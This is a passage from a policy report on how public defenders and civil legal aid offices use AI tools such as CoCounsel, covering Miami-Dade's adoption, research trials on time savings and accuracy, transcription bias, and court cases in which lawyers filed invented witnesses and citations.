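The office does not seem to have published what it pays. The business journal puts legal AI tools at roughly $150 to $1,000 per user per month, so 100 licences would cost between $180,000 and $1.2 million a year at list prices. That is 0.4% to 2.7% of a $44 million budget, and an early discount may have lowered the price.

Miami-Dade County's *FY 2026-27 Proposed Budget and Multi-Year Capital Plan* gives the public defender $780,000 for "licensing agreements and network support", but it has no separate line for AI, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, the county spends on CoCounsel. The money may come from the state, since Florida's constitution makes the state pay for defenders' salaries and for legal research services.

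The office's checking rules are also unclear. In *Revolutionizing Rights* (Butler, 2024), a profile for the research arm of Thomson Reuters, which now owns CoCounsel, Martinez insisted on a "human in the loop" because AI cannot replace human judgement. An office that adopts this principle still has to decide who checks what. AI CERTs describes weekly audits and a second signature on any list of citations that AI has produced. Those would be sensible rules, but Martinez mentions neither in his interviews with Butler and the business journal. The office does have someone in charge, as Stammbach and Henderson recommend. *Cindy Guerra*, a profile from the National Association of Counties (NACo), names Guerra as the senior lawyer who oversees the office's AI projects and negotiates agreements.

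The clearest binding rule comes from the local court. WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026) reported in May that lawyers in both counties must disclose when they used generative AI in a submission and must personally verify every citation and factual claim it produced. Miami-Dade Bar's *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* explains that people without lawyers are equally responsible for what they file. But the order covers only filings, so a defender who reads an AI summary of a video, decides the video is useless and never watches it does not have to tell the court.

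### Savings that nobody has measured

The best-known figures for CoCounsel come from legal nonprofits in Thomson Reuters' AI for Justice programme, not from Miami. Thomson Reuters (2025) announced that lawyers at these nonprofits were saving up to 15 hours a week, increasing their daily capacity by as much as 50% and preparing urgent case materials up to 75% faster. The company was reporting on its own product, and these figures are the best results rather than typical ones.

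The first AI CERTs article lists 15 hours, 50% and 75% as results from Miami-Dade, without the "up to", but later attributes the first two figures to the nonprofits. It also says that research for a motion fell from five hours to one, an 80% cut, while the company's other article gives a 25% cut. The first article carries a notice that some of its content may be AI-generated. A county official who looks up the Miami purchase could easily find these numbers and believe them.

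Nobody appears to have independently measured how many hours the office has saved, how often CoCounsel's drafts contained errors, or whether clients got more dismissals or shorter sentences. Even the reposted publicity says such results are still to come. AI CERTs reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel to the office, gave it an innovation award in November 2025, but the award is not an evaluation of the tool's results.

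Research on similar products gives a reason for caution. In a test that Cheong and colleagues cite, Lexis AI and Westlaw AI had error rates of 17 to 34%, and GPT-4 without a legal database had an error rate of 43%. The test did not cover CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters owns along with Westlaw, and OpenAI has since released much better models than GPT-4. Miami's lawyers therefore cannot learn from these figures how often today's CoCounsel is wrong.

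### Which parts of the job suit an assistant

Without results from Miami, the Princeton interviews are the best guide to where a commercial assistant might fit. Cheong and colleagues sorted public defenders' work into five areas.

Of the 17 people interviewed, 16 were eager to use AI to make sense of what prosecutors hand over. They most often wanted transcripts and summaries, partly because people read faster than they listen. Eight wanted a tool that could find a particular moment, such as a warehouse door opening in six hours of video. Five wanted help piecing files together or removing duplicates, and one of them had a case with more than 100,000 records. Three already used commercial tools in their offices, and one of them said jumping to the right point in a recording had just saved two hours.

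Eight people liked the idea of using AI to survey large amounts of law, for instance to show how every state treats a certain insanity defence. But many said that research and writing took up little of their time, and that they usually started a motion from an office template or an old motion. If so, a faster first draft saves them less time than it would save a lawyer who writes from scratch.

*Client communication.* Four people used AI, or were open to using it, to put letters into plainer language. One suggested asking for a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11). Nearly all of them thought a lawyer must still talk to the client, since people rarely confide in software about the worst things in their lives. Chatbots have also created work for lawyers, who have to talk some clients out of advice they got from ChatGPT.

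A lawyer cannot stop in the middle of an argument in court to check an AI assistant's answer, so a tool for live use would have to be almost perfect. Some courts also ban electronic devices. But several people thought AI could help before a hearing, by summarising testimony or drafting an opening statement. Martinez expects that within two or three years an AI system could listen to a trial and alert the judge and lawyers to apparent errors as they happen.

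A few of the interviewees would use AI to brainstorm strategy, but strategy depends on what the client wants and on local knowledge that isn't in any database. For example, one lawyer said that people charged with misdemeanours in Washington, D.C., have almost no reason to plead guilty, because the immediate penalties are minor and the conviction stays on their record. Strategy is also among the most sensitive information a lawyer has, and some would not type it into a chatbot.

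The ranking also makes sense because evidence work is easier to check. When the assistant points to a place in a recording, the lawyer can go there and look, but the lawyer has no recording to check when the question is whether a client should take a plea.

Most of the interviewees had not used AI professionally. Cost and office policy were barriers, with policies ranging from a ban on everything except Lexis and Westlaw to no rules. More than half the group also complained about quality. One lawyer had asked an AI research tool about temporary insanity in Missouri and received a confident answer, but the cited case did not support it.

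All the participants worried about confidentiality, and an office might be unable to use even the most secure assistant on the market for some of its most difficult cases. Prosecutors sometimes hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that identify informants, only if the defence agrees not to put them into an AI system. Two participants said that such agreements ruled out even automatic transcription.

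These findings come from 14 interviews between March 2025 and March 2026, a period when the tools changed substantially. Only one federal defender office arranged interviews for its staff. The researchers could offer $50 to private lawyers and law professors but not to government employees, which probably made the group even less typical of defenders. They interviewed no clients. They also asked mainly about legal research at first and added questions about other work later, so the counts for each area are not strictly comparable. Evidence review still ranked first, which makes the ranking more convincing, but it reflects what defenders want from AI rather than how well the tools perform.

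### How software reviews a recording

Other defender offices have also started by using AI to review evidence. In 2023, Route Fifty's *How one public defender's office is embracing tech* reported that Los Angeles County's defenders were using AI to transcribe body-camera footage, security video and 911 calls. In Kentucky, a regional manager told Governing that the software helps lawyers quickly find what may help or damage a case. Reynolds's *Locked in* describes JusticeText, a startup whose tool picks out key evidence for defenders. The startup has added a feature based on ChatGPT.

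Products differ, but the review of body-camera video usually goes like this:

1. The lawyer uploads the files from the prosecutor. If several officers wore cameras, the software lines up the recordings by time.
2. A speech recognition model cuts the sound into short slices, estimates which words it contains and writes the likeliest text, with a time for each word or phrase.
3. Another model groups the speech by voice and labels the speakers.
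4. A language model reads the transcript, writes a summary and flags important moments, such as the Miranda warnings, in which police tell a suspect in custody about the right to silence and to a lawyer.
5. The lawyer searches the transcript or asks a question about it, then clicks on a result to watch that part of the video.
6. The lawyer corrects the passages that matter and cuts clips for a hearing or for cross-examination.

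An error at one step carries over into the next. If the software attributes an officer's words to the client in step 3, the summary in step 4 may contain a confession the client never made.

Engineers measure transcription with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

An average error rate is a poor guide to whether a transcript is safe to rely on. Suppose a client says, "Well, I never gave him the bag." Leaving out either "well" or "never" gives an error rate of one in seven, or 14%, but only the omission of "never" turns the denial into a confession.

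The errors also affect some clients more than others. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer errors, but an office should not assume that the gap has closed. In *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019), working court reporters in Philadelphia transcribed recordings of African American English and got only about 60% of the sentences fully right. A human transcript is therefore not automatically safer, and a lawyer who knows how the client talks may need to listen to the original recording.

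Small differences in a transcript can decide a motion. In *State v. Demesme* (2017), a Louisiana suspect asked the police to "just give me a lawyer, dawg". A state supreme court justice wrote that a reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to count as a request for counsel. A transcript that leaves out the comma makes that reading easier.

In Miami, many recordings are in Spanish or Haitian Creole, and some speakers switch languages mid-sentence. If the software transcribes 95% of sentences correctly and translates 95% correctly, and the errors are independent, only about 90% will be right after both steps. The software is likely to make more errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish, because developers have much less recorded speech to train on. Meanings also vary by region. "Ahorita" usually means "right now" or "in a moment" to a Mexican speaker but often "later" to a Cuban one, so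 a mistranslation could change a client's account of when something happened.

Jail calls go through the same steps, but the audio is worse. Jails record most calls between prisoners and their families, and prosecutors search them for admissions. A defender wants to find anything damaging before the prosecutor uses it, but the calls are long, and people use nicknames and leave things unsaid. A search for "gun" will miss a caller who says "that thing from my cousin's". A search by meaning might find that call, or it might return every call that mentions a cousin.

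Phone data starts as a file of messages, photographs, call logs and locations. The software removes duplicates, reads any text inside images, builds a search index and sorts everything by time. Many phones and apps store times in UTC, the international standard, which is four or five hours ahead of Miami. A message stamped 2:10 a.m. on Saturday in UTC was therefore sent on Friday evening in Miami, and a timeline that mixes UTC and local time could make a true alibi look false or a false one look true.

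The transcript also records only speech, so searching it will not find an officer silently reaching into a client's pocket. Some newer models also analyse the images, but Cheong and colleagues warn that even advanced ones can miss details in blurry footage.

The defenders in the interviews check a search result by playing the recording at that point. This catches words the software got wrong, but not moments it failed to flag. Checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, Cheong and colleagues note, while checking whether an assistant flagged the right events in 200 hours of video is a far larger job. Several interviewees said that they still watch the recordings themselves as a case progresses. That is the safest practice, and it gives back much of the time saved. (An office can estimate how much a tool misses by having people review a sample in full.)

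### Does competent defence now require AI?

In *Parity in Practice*, a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, Clark (2026) argues that defenders have an ethical obligation to use AI. American criminal trials depend on each side testing the other's case. Prosecutors already use AI to manage evidence, speed up its disclosure and review old convictions. Clark argues that if the defence cannot examine the evidence as thoroughly, its work may fall below constitutional and ethical standards. Clark therefore wants defence lawyers to adopt written AI policies within a year, train their staff and find out how local prosecutors use AI.

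Miami-Dade's public accounts offer some support for the worry about parity with prosecutors. The table compares the current proposal with Miami-Dade County's *FY 2023-24 Adopted Budget and Multi-Year Capital Plan*.

| County funding | 2023–24, adopted | 2026–27, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public defender | $4.832 million | $4.832 million |
| of which licences and network support | $0.780 million | $0.780 million |
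| Prosecutor (State Attorney) | $14.870 million | $16.534 million |
| of which digital evidence unit | $1.037 million | $1.870 million |

County money for the prosecutor's digital evidence unit rose by 80%, while the defender's total county funding did not change. The state pays most of the costs of both offices, so these figures cover only part of their funding. But Martinez describes a similar imbalance in people. Prosecutors can rely on large numbers of police to investigate for them, and he sees AI as a way to offset that advantage.

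Since 2012, the American Bar Association has told lawyers in its model rules to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology, so a duty to understand AI is easy to defend. A defender who knows nothing about AI cannot challenge an AI transcript that the prosecutor brings to court. A duty to use AI is harder to defend as a general rule, because prosecutors' use of it doesn't prove that it is good practice. Clark quotes a Vanderbilt University project that found it "often unclear how accurately and fairly these tools complete the task", and prosecutors, too, have filed briefs with invented quotations.

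Clark's argument is strongest for evidence review. If a prosecutor hands over 200 hours of recordings and the defender has time to watch ten, an imperfect search of the other 190 is better for the client than no search. This would be true even if the prosecutor used no AI. The argument is much weaker for drafting, where a defender with a good template may lose nothing by not using the assistant. Clark also extends the obligation to the courtroom, which the Princeton interviewees considered one of the least suitable places for AI.

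Courts could rarely enforce a duty to use AI after a conviction, because few clients could meet the *Strickland* test for ineffective counsel. The duty could also fall hardest on lawyers who cannot afford AI, such as the appointed lawyer in Washington State who had no Westlaw subscription. Clark acknowledges that cost is a serious barrier, especially for lawyers who work alone. A fair version of the duty would therefore also bind the governments that pay for the defence.

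A prosecutor who uses AI on a set of recordings should not be able to forbid the defence to do the same. Defenders could ask for this parity, which costs almost nothing. Judges and prosecutors could write protective orders that allow a named, secure tool instead of banning AI outright.

In some places both sides already use AI. Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026) reported in November that the district attorney and the public defender in Ventura County, California, both use it. Thomson Reuters' *When every case is someone's freedom* advertises that courts, prosecutors and defenders all use CoCounsel, in the federal system and in 47 states. Equal access is fairer, but if the police, the prosecutor and the defender all read a transcript from the same software, they may all miss the same word.

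### Dependence on the seller

The Miami purchase shows how quickly a supplier can change owners. The office chose a product from Casetext, and Thomson Reuters completed its $650 million acquisition of the company in August 2023. The new owner had more money and a large legal database. But an office that signs up at a steep discount has no guarantee of that price at renewal, and by then its lawyers may have years of notes and transcripts in the system.

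Cheong and colleagues worry that expensive AI on top of already expensive legal databases will leave defenders further behind. They also point out that no public test lets an office check a seller's claims about accuracy or confidentiality. A seller's promise not to keep data may also depend on another company. According to the reposted article about Miami, CoCounsel used a connection to OpenAI's model under which client data were neither stored nor used for training, so the office had to trust both companies.

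One reply is to run the model inside the office. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data* (Cozier, 2026) proposes a system for video, audio and other evidence that would run on defender offices' own equipment, much as New Jersey keeps its search tool on state servers. Cheong and colleagues also favour this approach, saying that open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 can run on ordinary laptops and that the defender tasks best suited to AI do not need the most advanced models. They cite research in which locally run models came close to human accuracy at identifying substance problems in child welfare investigations, a much narrower task than reviewing a murder file. Two of the researchers also built New Jersey's tool, so they have a stake in this approach.

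Local software makes an office depend on whoever installs it, secures it and tests each new version. An office with 400 employees can hire someone to do this, but a lawyer who takes appointed cases alone probably cannot, and may be safer with a commercial product than a home-made one. Most defenders relied on Lexis or Westlaw long before AI. Offices that buy can limit the risk of depending on a seller by signing short contracts, capping price rises and insisting on the right to export their files in a usable format. They should also keep the original recordings outside the seller's system.

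### Who gets the hours saved

The objection that should worry a chief defender most is that if software saves time, a county board may give the office more cases or fewer lawyers. Sellers encourage the idea. On its page marketing CoCounsel to public defenders, Thomson Reuters says that a legal aid organisation in California took on 20% more cases "without hiring additional attorneys". A budget official could read that as a reason not to fund new posts.

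If each of Miami's 230 lawyers saved five hours a week for 48 weeks of the year, the total would be 55,200 hours, or a year's work for about 27 lawyers. A board looking for savings might try to cut that many jobs.

Given the caseload, that would be a mistake. Even if all 326 of a Miami lawyer's cases were less serious misdemeanours, the National Public Defense Workload Study would allow 13.8 hours for each, or about 4,500 hours a year. Saving 240 hours would reduce this to about 4,260, still more than twice the 2,080 hours in a working year. The comparison is rough, since some of the 75,000 cases probably end quickly, but the gap is far too large for a saving of this size to close.

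Counting cases also hides the growth in work per case. Martinez says that crime is down overall but that digital evidence has greatly increased the work each case takes. Defenders never had time to watch much of the video that AI now helps with, so the main benefit is that someone looks at recordings that would have gone unopened. A board that counts only closed cases will miss this benefit or assume that the time saved is available for new clients.

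Before buying, an office can protect itself by agreeing with its funder on what will happen to any time saved. It could record the number of cases and the hours of video its lawyers received and reviewed, and it should not repeat a seller's best-case figures in a budget request. These steps would not bind a judge like Harry Dorfman in San Francisco, who did not rely on any savings from AI when he decided that Mano Raju's office had enough lawyers. Refusing the software would not guarantee more money either. Miami-Dade County gave its public defender $4.832 million in 2022–23, when, by the earliest account, the office was only beginning to use CoCounsel, and it proposes the same amount for 2026–27.

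## Civil legal aid: what trials of AI with staff have measured

Miami's public defenders have no independent measurement of the time CoCounsel saves them, but researchers have tried to measure what AI does for staff in civil legal aid. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) describe what they believe was the first field study of lawyers using generative AI. Colleen Chien is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Miriam Kim is a partner at the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson. They released a draft of their results in March 2024.

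### The Berkeley pilot

The project began with a survey of 202 legal aid professionals. Chien and Kim then gave 91 people one to two months of free access to paid AI tools. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, these were GPT-4, CoCounsel and Gavel, a program that turns document templates into fillable forms. Participants mostly used the tools for tasks they considered lower-risk, such as summarising documents, doing preliminary research, writing first drafts, and putting legal language into plainer English or another language. One director at Legal Aid of North Carolina used Gavel to make a power of attorney form for volunteer lawyers.

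By the end, 90% of participants said they were more productive and 75% planned to keep using generative AI. Only a quarter described the increase as medium to high.

Only one part of the study was a randomised trial, although people often describe the whole study that way. LSC's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* explains that every participant got the AI tools. Chien and Kim randomly chose some of them to also receive what they called "concierge" support: office hours, individual assistance and examples of how colleagues had used the tools. The 90% figure therefore has no comparison group to show how productive participants would have been without AI, and it relies on their own impressions. Some of the gain may not come from language models, since office software could fill in templates long before they existed.

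The randomised comparison does show that support mattered. In the group with concierge help, 88% reported positive effects from the tools, compared with 62% of those with access alone. These are also self-reports, and people who received friendly help may answer more favourably. Still, a gap of 26 percentage points is a good reason for a legal aid office to budget for training when it buys licences.

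Before the pilot, women were a third as likely as men to be using AI. Half of the women in the survey were unsure about using it or did not plan to, compared with 28% of the men. By the end, Chien and Kim found no statistically significant difference between men's and women's results. This matters because most lawyers in the field are women, but the study was a before-and-after comparison and does not show what caused the change. With only 91 participants, it could also have missed a moderate difference.

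### Experiments in which some people had no AI

To measure the effect of AI tools, researchers have to withhold them from some people. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) was the first study to do this, and it tested GPT-4 with 59 law students. The students worked much faster with AI, but their legal analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

Four later experiments used newer tools or came closer to legal aid work.

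*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering. Each of the 127 students did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, in random combinations. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, an analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement. The trial ran in October and November 2024, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

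Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a second trial, by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues, in which about 100 students wrote a memo explaining an unfamiliar legal rule. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a third, in which 66 law students checked debt cases that the defendant had not answered. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth, in which 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits answered questions about food benefits.

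| Experiment | Tool | Time | Quality | Invented sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarcz and colleagues: six legal tasks | Vincent AI | 14–37% less on five tasks | 8–15% better on four tasks | 3 |
| The same | o1-preview | 12–28% less on five tasks | 10–28% better on four tasks | 11 |
| Minnesota Law: memo from five sources | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Less | 50–70% better | Researchers supplied the sources |
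| Worledge and colleagues: checking debt cases | Purpose-built assistant using GPT-4.1 | 25.9% less | Accuracy up 5.3 points | Software discarded any quotation it could not find in the file |
| Gosciak and colleagues: benefits questions | Prepared chatbot answers | 37 seconds a question, against 38 | Correct answers up from 49% to 70% | Researchers planted wrong answers on purpose |

The time figures for the first experiment come from a draft that LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) covered. The published article instead gives productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which an office could easily mistake for time savings. Someone who does a job in 37% less time can do about 59% more of it in a day (1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59), so the larger productivity figures must also include improvements in the quality of the work. They are little help in estimating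 how many more tenants a lawyer could see.

The 127 students produced about 254 pieces of work with each tool, so even o1-preview's 11 hallucinations come to about one in every 23 pieces. Vincent's three hallucinations were about as many as the students produced without AI, according to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025). OpenAI and vLex, which makes Vincent, gave the students free access but did not fund the trial. Two law firms and the two law schools involved funded Schwarcz and colleagues' work.

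### Better writing and better answers

Most of the improvement in that trial was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Those gains don't help a tenant if the letter gives the wrong deadline, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Using o1-preview made students more accurate only when they had to analyse a single document they had been given, in this case a complaint. Legal aid staff often do a similar task when a tenant brings in one eviction notice and needs to know what it means.

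Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the Minnesota trial, describes what the students did after the first memo. Without AI, they all answered six questions from memory and then applied the rule to a client's problem. Those who had used AI at the start did better on the client's problem, which suggests that it had not stopped them learning. However, students could consult their earlier memos, and the AI group's were better, which may explain the result.

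In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their work with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, and some of the stronger ones got worse. Part of this may be chance, because students with unusually high first scores tend to score lower the next time regardless, and no group revised without AI for comparison. The researchers advise lawyers to avoid using AI under artificially tight time limits or when tired. This advice is still awkward for legal aid, because an overloaded office is most tempted to use AI under those conditions.

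Law students are a reasonable stand-in for new legal aid lawyers, or for volunteers from commercial firms who have never handled an eviction, but much less so for experienced housing lawyers. Like a defender with a good template, a lawyer who has written the same letter 200 times has less to gain from AI, but is also more likely to spot its mistakes. The students also had no clients waiting, and non-disclosure agreements have little to do with legal aid.

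The debt cases are closer to legal aid work, because a lawyer defending someone against a debt buyer looks for many of the same defects that the students looked for on the court's behalf: a claim filed too late, a missing record of who owned the debt, or a demand for more than the complaint asked for. The assistant showed the passage behind each recommendation, highlighted in the original file. This helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the balance owed, where errors fell by 62%. It helped less when they had to reason about what they found. In the six reviews of files with a defective chain of ownership, both groups missed half the defects.

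### What a wrong suggestion does

Of the participants in these trials, the caseworkers in the food benefits experiment are the best match for legal aid staff. They worked for outreach organisations, had about four years of experience on average, and helped clients with many programmes. Gosciak and colleagues based their questions on the kinds of mistakes that government auditors find in food benefit cases. This made the questions hard, and caseworkers without AI answered only 49% correctly.

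The other caseworkers saw a chatbot suggestion next to each question. Language models had generated the suggestions in advance, and the researchers chose which ones to show, varying the number of wrong suggestions from 0 to 21 out of 45. With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers got 76% of the questions right. They could have scored higher by copying every suggestion, but they had no reliable way of knowing that. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

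The effect of each suggestion depended on how hard the question was. These figures cover the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion:

| Question | Correct without AI | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

From this, an office can work out how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. On easy questions a right suggestion adds 10.4 points and a wrong one takes away 45.3. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, the two effects cancel out when

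10.4 × *p* = 45.3 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.81. On hard questions the same calculation gives 0.17. A chatbot that is right half the time would therefore help caseworkers with hard questions and do real damage on easy ones. Only four of the questions were easy, so 81% is a rough figure, but the direction makes sense. People have more to lose from bad advice on subjects they already understand.

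A real chatbot that inspired the experiment got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form. It got 76% right on a smaller set that researchers also asked in open-ended form, as a client would. The nonprofit caseworkers also had an easier task than they would at work, since the suggestions appeared automatically and they did not have to write a prompt. Even so, they saved no time, because reading the suggestion took about as long as they would otherwise have spent thinking.

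### From the experiment to the office

That chatbot came from Nava, a company that builds software for government services. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers at six organisations who had access to it for 14 weeks. About 65% of them used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week, and use declined over time. An assistant that people consult once a week can't save many hours, however accurate it is. The evidence on whether the chatbot eased caseworkers' work was inconclusive. Nava's staff wrote the evaluation with university researchers, so the modest results are more believable than favourable ones would have been.

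Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on matters such as benefits, debt and housing, has tried a different arrangement. Its assistant, Caddy, never answers a client. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process:

1. An adviser who is helping a client types a question.
2. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links.
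3. A supervisor edits the draft and approves or rejects it.
4. The adviser explains the approved answer to the client.

In a randomised trial, 80% of the AI assistant Caddy's draft answers were good enough to pass on without changes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy*. Answers took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check, compared with ten minutes previously, a 60% reduction. *Frontline services*, a British government page that lists Caddy as live, more cautiously reports that response time was halved.

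The four minutes measure how long the adviser waits, not how much work staff do. Supervisors were the bottleneck before Caddy, and they still have to read every draft. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice has considered allowing this for experienced staff. But one draft in five needed changes, and the Los Angeles results give reason to doubt that advisers would notice which ones, because caseworkers there were bad at telling when a chatbot was wrong.

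### How many legal aid workers use AI

In a widely repeated finding, Everlaw's *The AI Advantage* reports that 74% of legal aid professionals use AI in their work, twice the 37% found among legal professionals in general. Everlaw, which sells software for searching legal evidence, ran the survey in May 2025 with the National Legal Aid & Defender Association, the volunteering platform Paladin and the legal technology site LawSites. LawSites reported the result as 74% of legal aid organisations, but the survey counted people, so five respondents from one office would count five times.

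The comparison with 37% is weak because the two surveys measured different things. The 37% comes from a separate Everlaw survey of 299 people and counts those "actively using generative AI". The 74% counts anyone who uses AI at all, including the 28% of respondents who use it only when a specific need arises. Without them, the legal aid figure falls to about 46%. With 112 respondents, chance could move that figure by about nine points in either direction, enough to nearly close the gap with 37%. People who use AI may also be more willing to answer a software company's survey about it.

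Forty percent of these respondents used AI at least once a week. They ranked confidentiality as the top obstacle, just ahead of hallucinations and poor quality, and well ahead of cost. Public defenders told Cheong and colleagues much the same.

### What checking takes back

To find out whether AI saves time, an office has to count the whole job, including checking the AI's work. For example, lawyers at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, write a similar letter for many clients. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's account of a student project there, the project team estimated that the letter takes two to three hours by hand. With AI, they estimated that it might take a few minutes to draft and perhaps 15 minutes to review.

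Take 150 minutes for the letter by hand and 5 minutes for the AI draft. A 15-minute review would leave a saving of 130 minutes. But suppose the letter contains 12 facts about the client and 4 statements of law, and the lawyer compares each with its source. At two minutes per fact and six per legal statement, checking takes 48 minutes. Suppose also that one draft in five is so poor that the lawyer starts again by hand. Then, on average,

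net saving = time by hand − drafting − checking − (share of failed drafts × time by hand)

= 150 − 5 − 48 − (0.2 × 150) = 67 minutes.

Proper checking and failed drafts use up almost half of the 130 minutes saved per letter. The remaining 67 minutes still add up to about 112 hours over 100 letters, or nearly three working weeks. The assumptions are deliberately strict, since a lawyer who knows the client can check the facts faster, and letters written without the tool can also contain mistakes and should be checked. Even so, the tool would save time unless more than about 65% of its drafts failed.

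Whether AI saves time overall depends on the task, because checking time rises with the number of statements, while the saving depends on how long they would have taken to write. A long letter with few facts is a good candidate, but a short answer about benefits is a poor one because looking up the rule may be the entire job. The debt experiment falls in between. Including the time they spent checking, students saved about 13 seconds on each of seven legal requirements, or a minute and a half per case.

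### Clients served and cases won

These studies measured what staff said, how fast they worked and how good their answers were, but not what happened to clients. Gosciak and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that whether people receive food benefits depends on many things besides a caseworker's answer.

Claims about the number of clients served are mostly forecasts. In the Everlaw survey, 90% of respondents thought they could serve more people if they used AI to its full potential, and 17% thought they could serve over 50% more. Thomson Reuters gives a California example of 20% more cases, but it has no comparison group. Saving time also lets an office serve more clients only if it keeps its lawyers, which was the worry in Miami.

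Caddy's trial came closest to measuring results for clients. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers who had it were, by their own account, 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue. Nobody followed up with clients later to check whether their problems had been resolved.

The debt experiment is the nearest evidence on cases won, though its decisions were only practice. Worledge and colleagues first audited 188 real judgments from the Los Angeles court and found that 4% should never have been granted. A tool that caught those would protect people who had no lawyer and never came to court. In the experiment, students with the assistant rejected 82% of cases with such fatal defects, compared with 73% for students without it. This is not a clear gain, because the difference is between nine and eight cases out of eleven.

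Better evidence on clients may come from Britain, where the Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a housing advice chatbot. It will measure whether fewer people reach the point where a council has a legal duty to help them with homelessness. The chatbot advises the public directly, so the trial will not test whether a legal aid lawyer with an AI assistant keeps more tenants in their homes. To test that, researchers would have to give the assistant to some lawyers and not to others, and follow their clients' cases to the end.

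## Invented witnesses and invented cases: New Mexico, Nevada County and Haringey

No research trial has yet followed legal aid clients to the end of their cases, so court records are the best evidence of how AI errors affect clients. The records are a biased sample, because judges rarely write about AI unless something has gone wrong. But they show in detail how an invented fact or case gets into a filing, who notices it and what happens afterwards.

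### A murder appeal in New Mexico

In 2025 a New Mexico court sentenced Oscar Renee Sandoval to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. He had pleaded not guilty, and Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, took on his appeal. A lawyer who was not at the trial has to learn what happened from the record. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming it would produce "a bulletproof summary", according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report from September 2026.

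The brief Aarons filed in the New Mexico Supreme Court contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. One invented passage described the shooter as wearing dark pants and a white shirt. The trade newsletter Internet for Lawyers reports that the brief also attributed invented testimony to at least one real witness, and that the court itself found the errors. Reuters says only that the justices ordered Aarons in August to explain them.

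At a hearing on 21 August, Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked Aarons whether he watched the news, saying that lawyers' trouble with AI hallucinations was in it every day. The court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to the state's disciplinary board. The radio station KANW (2026) mentioned the contempt finding on 26 August, but Reuters dates the ruling to 9 September. The justices found that he had shown no remorse and little concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, had made an honest mistake and had not understood how much AI could hallucinate.

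Kim Chavez Cook, a New Mexico public defender, took over the appeal on 2 September. It was still pending when Reuters reported the fine.

It is unclear whether the public paid Aarons. Reuters calls him a private attorney, but New Mexico's public defender also pays private lawyers to take cases on contract. The transfer to Cook suggests that Sandoval now qualifies for free counsel. He may have qualified from the start, or he or his family may have paid Aarons and run out of money. The case is therefore not evidence that publicly funded lawyers are careless with AI.

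It is still a warning for public defenders, because Aarons used AI to summarise a record, the kind of work they most want help with. He had given ChatGPT the transcript, whereas hallucination is best known as a problem of legal research, where the model lacks the right source. One plausible explanation is that the record of a murder trial can be longer than a chatbot can process at once, so the software may pass only parts of it to the model, which fills the gaps with what witnesses in such trials usually say.

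### Six prosecution briefs in Nevada County

In August 2025, the public defender's office in Nevada County, California, and the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps asked a state appeals court to release Kyle Kjoller, who was in jail awaiting trial. The district attorney's answer cited eight cases, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Three did not exist, and three more contained nothing like what the prosecutors claimed. One of the false citations was for a decision about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon.

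The defence lawyers later found errors in other cases. Civil Rights Corps' *Petitioner’s Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order* (2026) lists six briefs. The reply is one side's argument, but the district attorney's office has admitted to serious citation errors in all four cases.

| Defendant | Briefs filed in 2025 | What prosecutors wanted | Main errors | Who found them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
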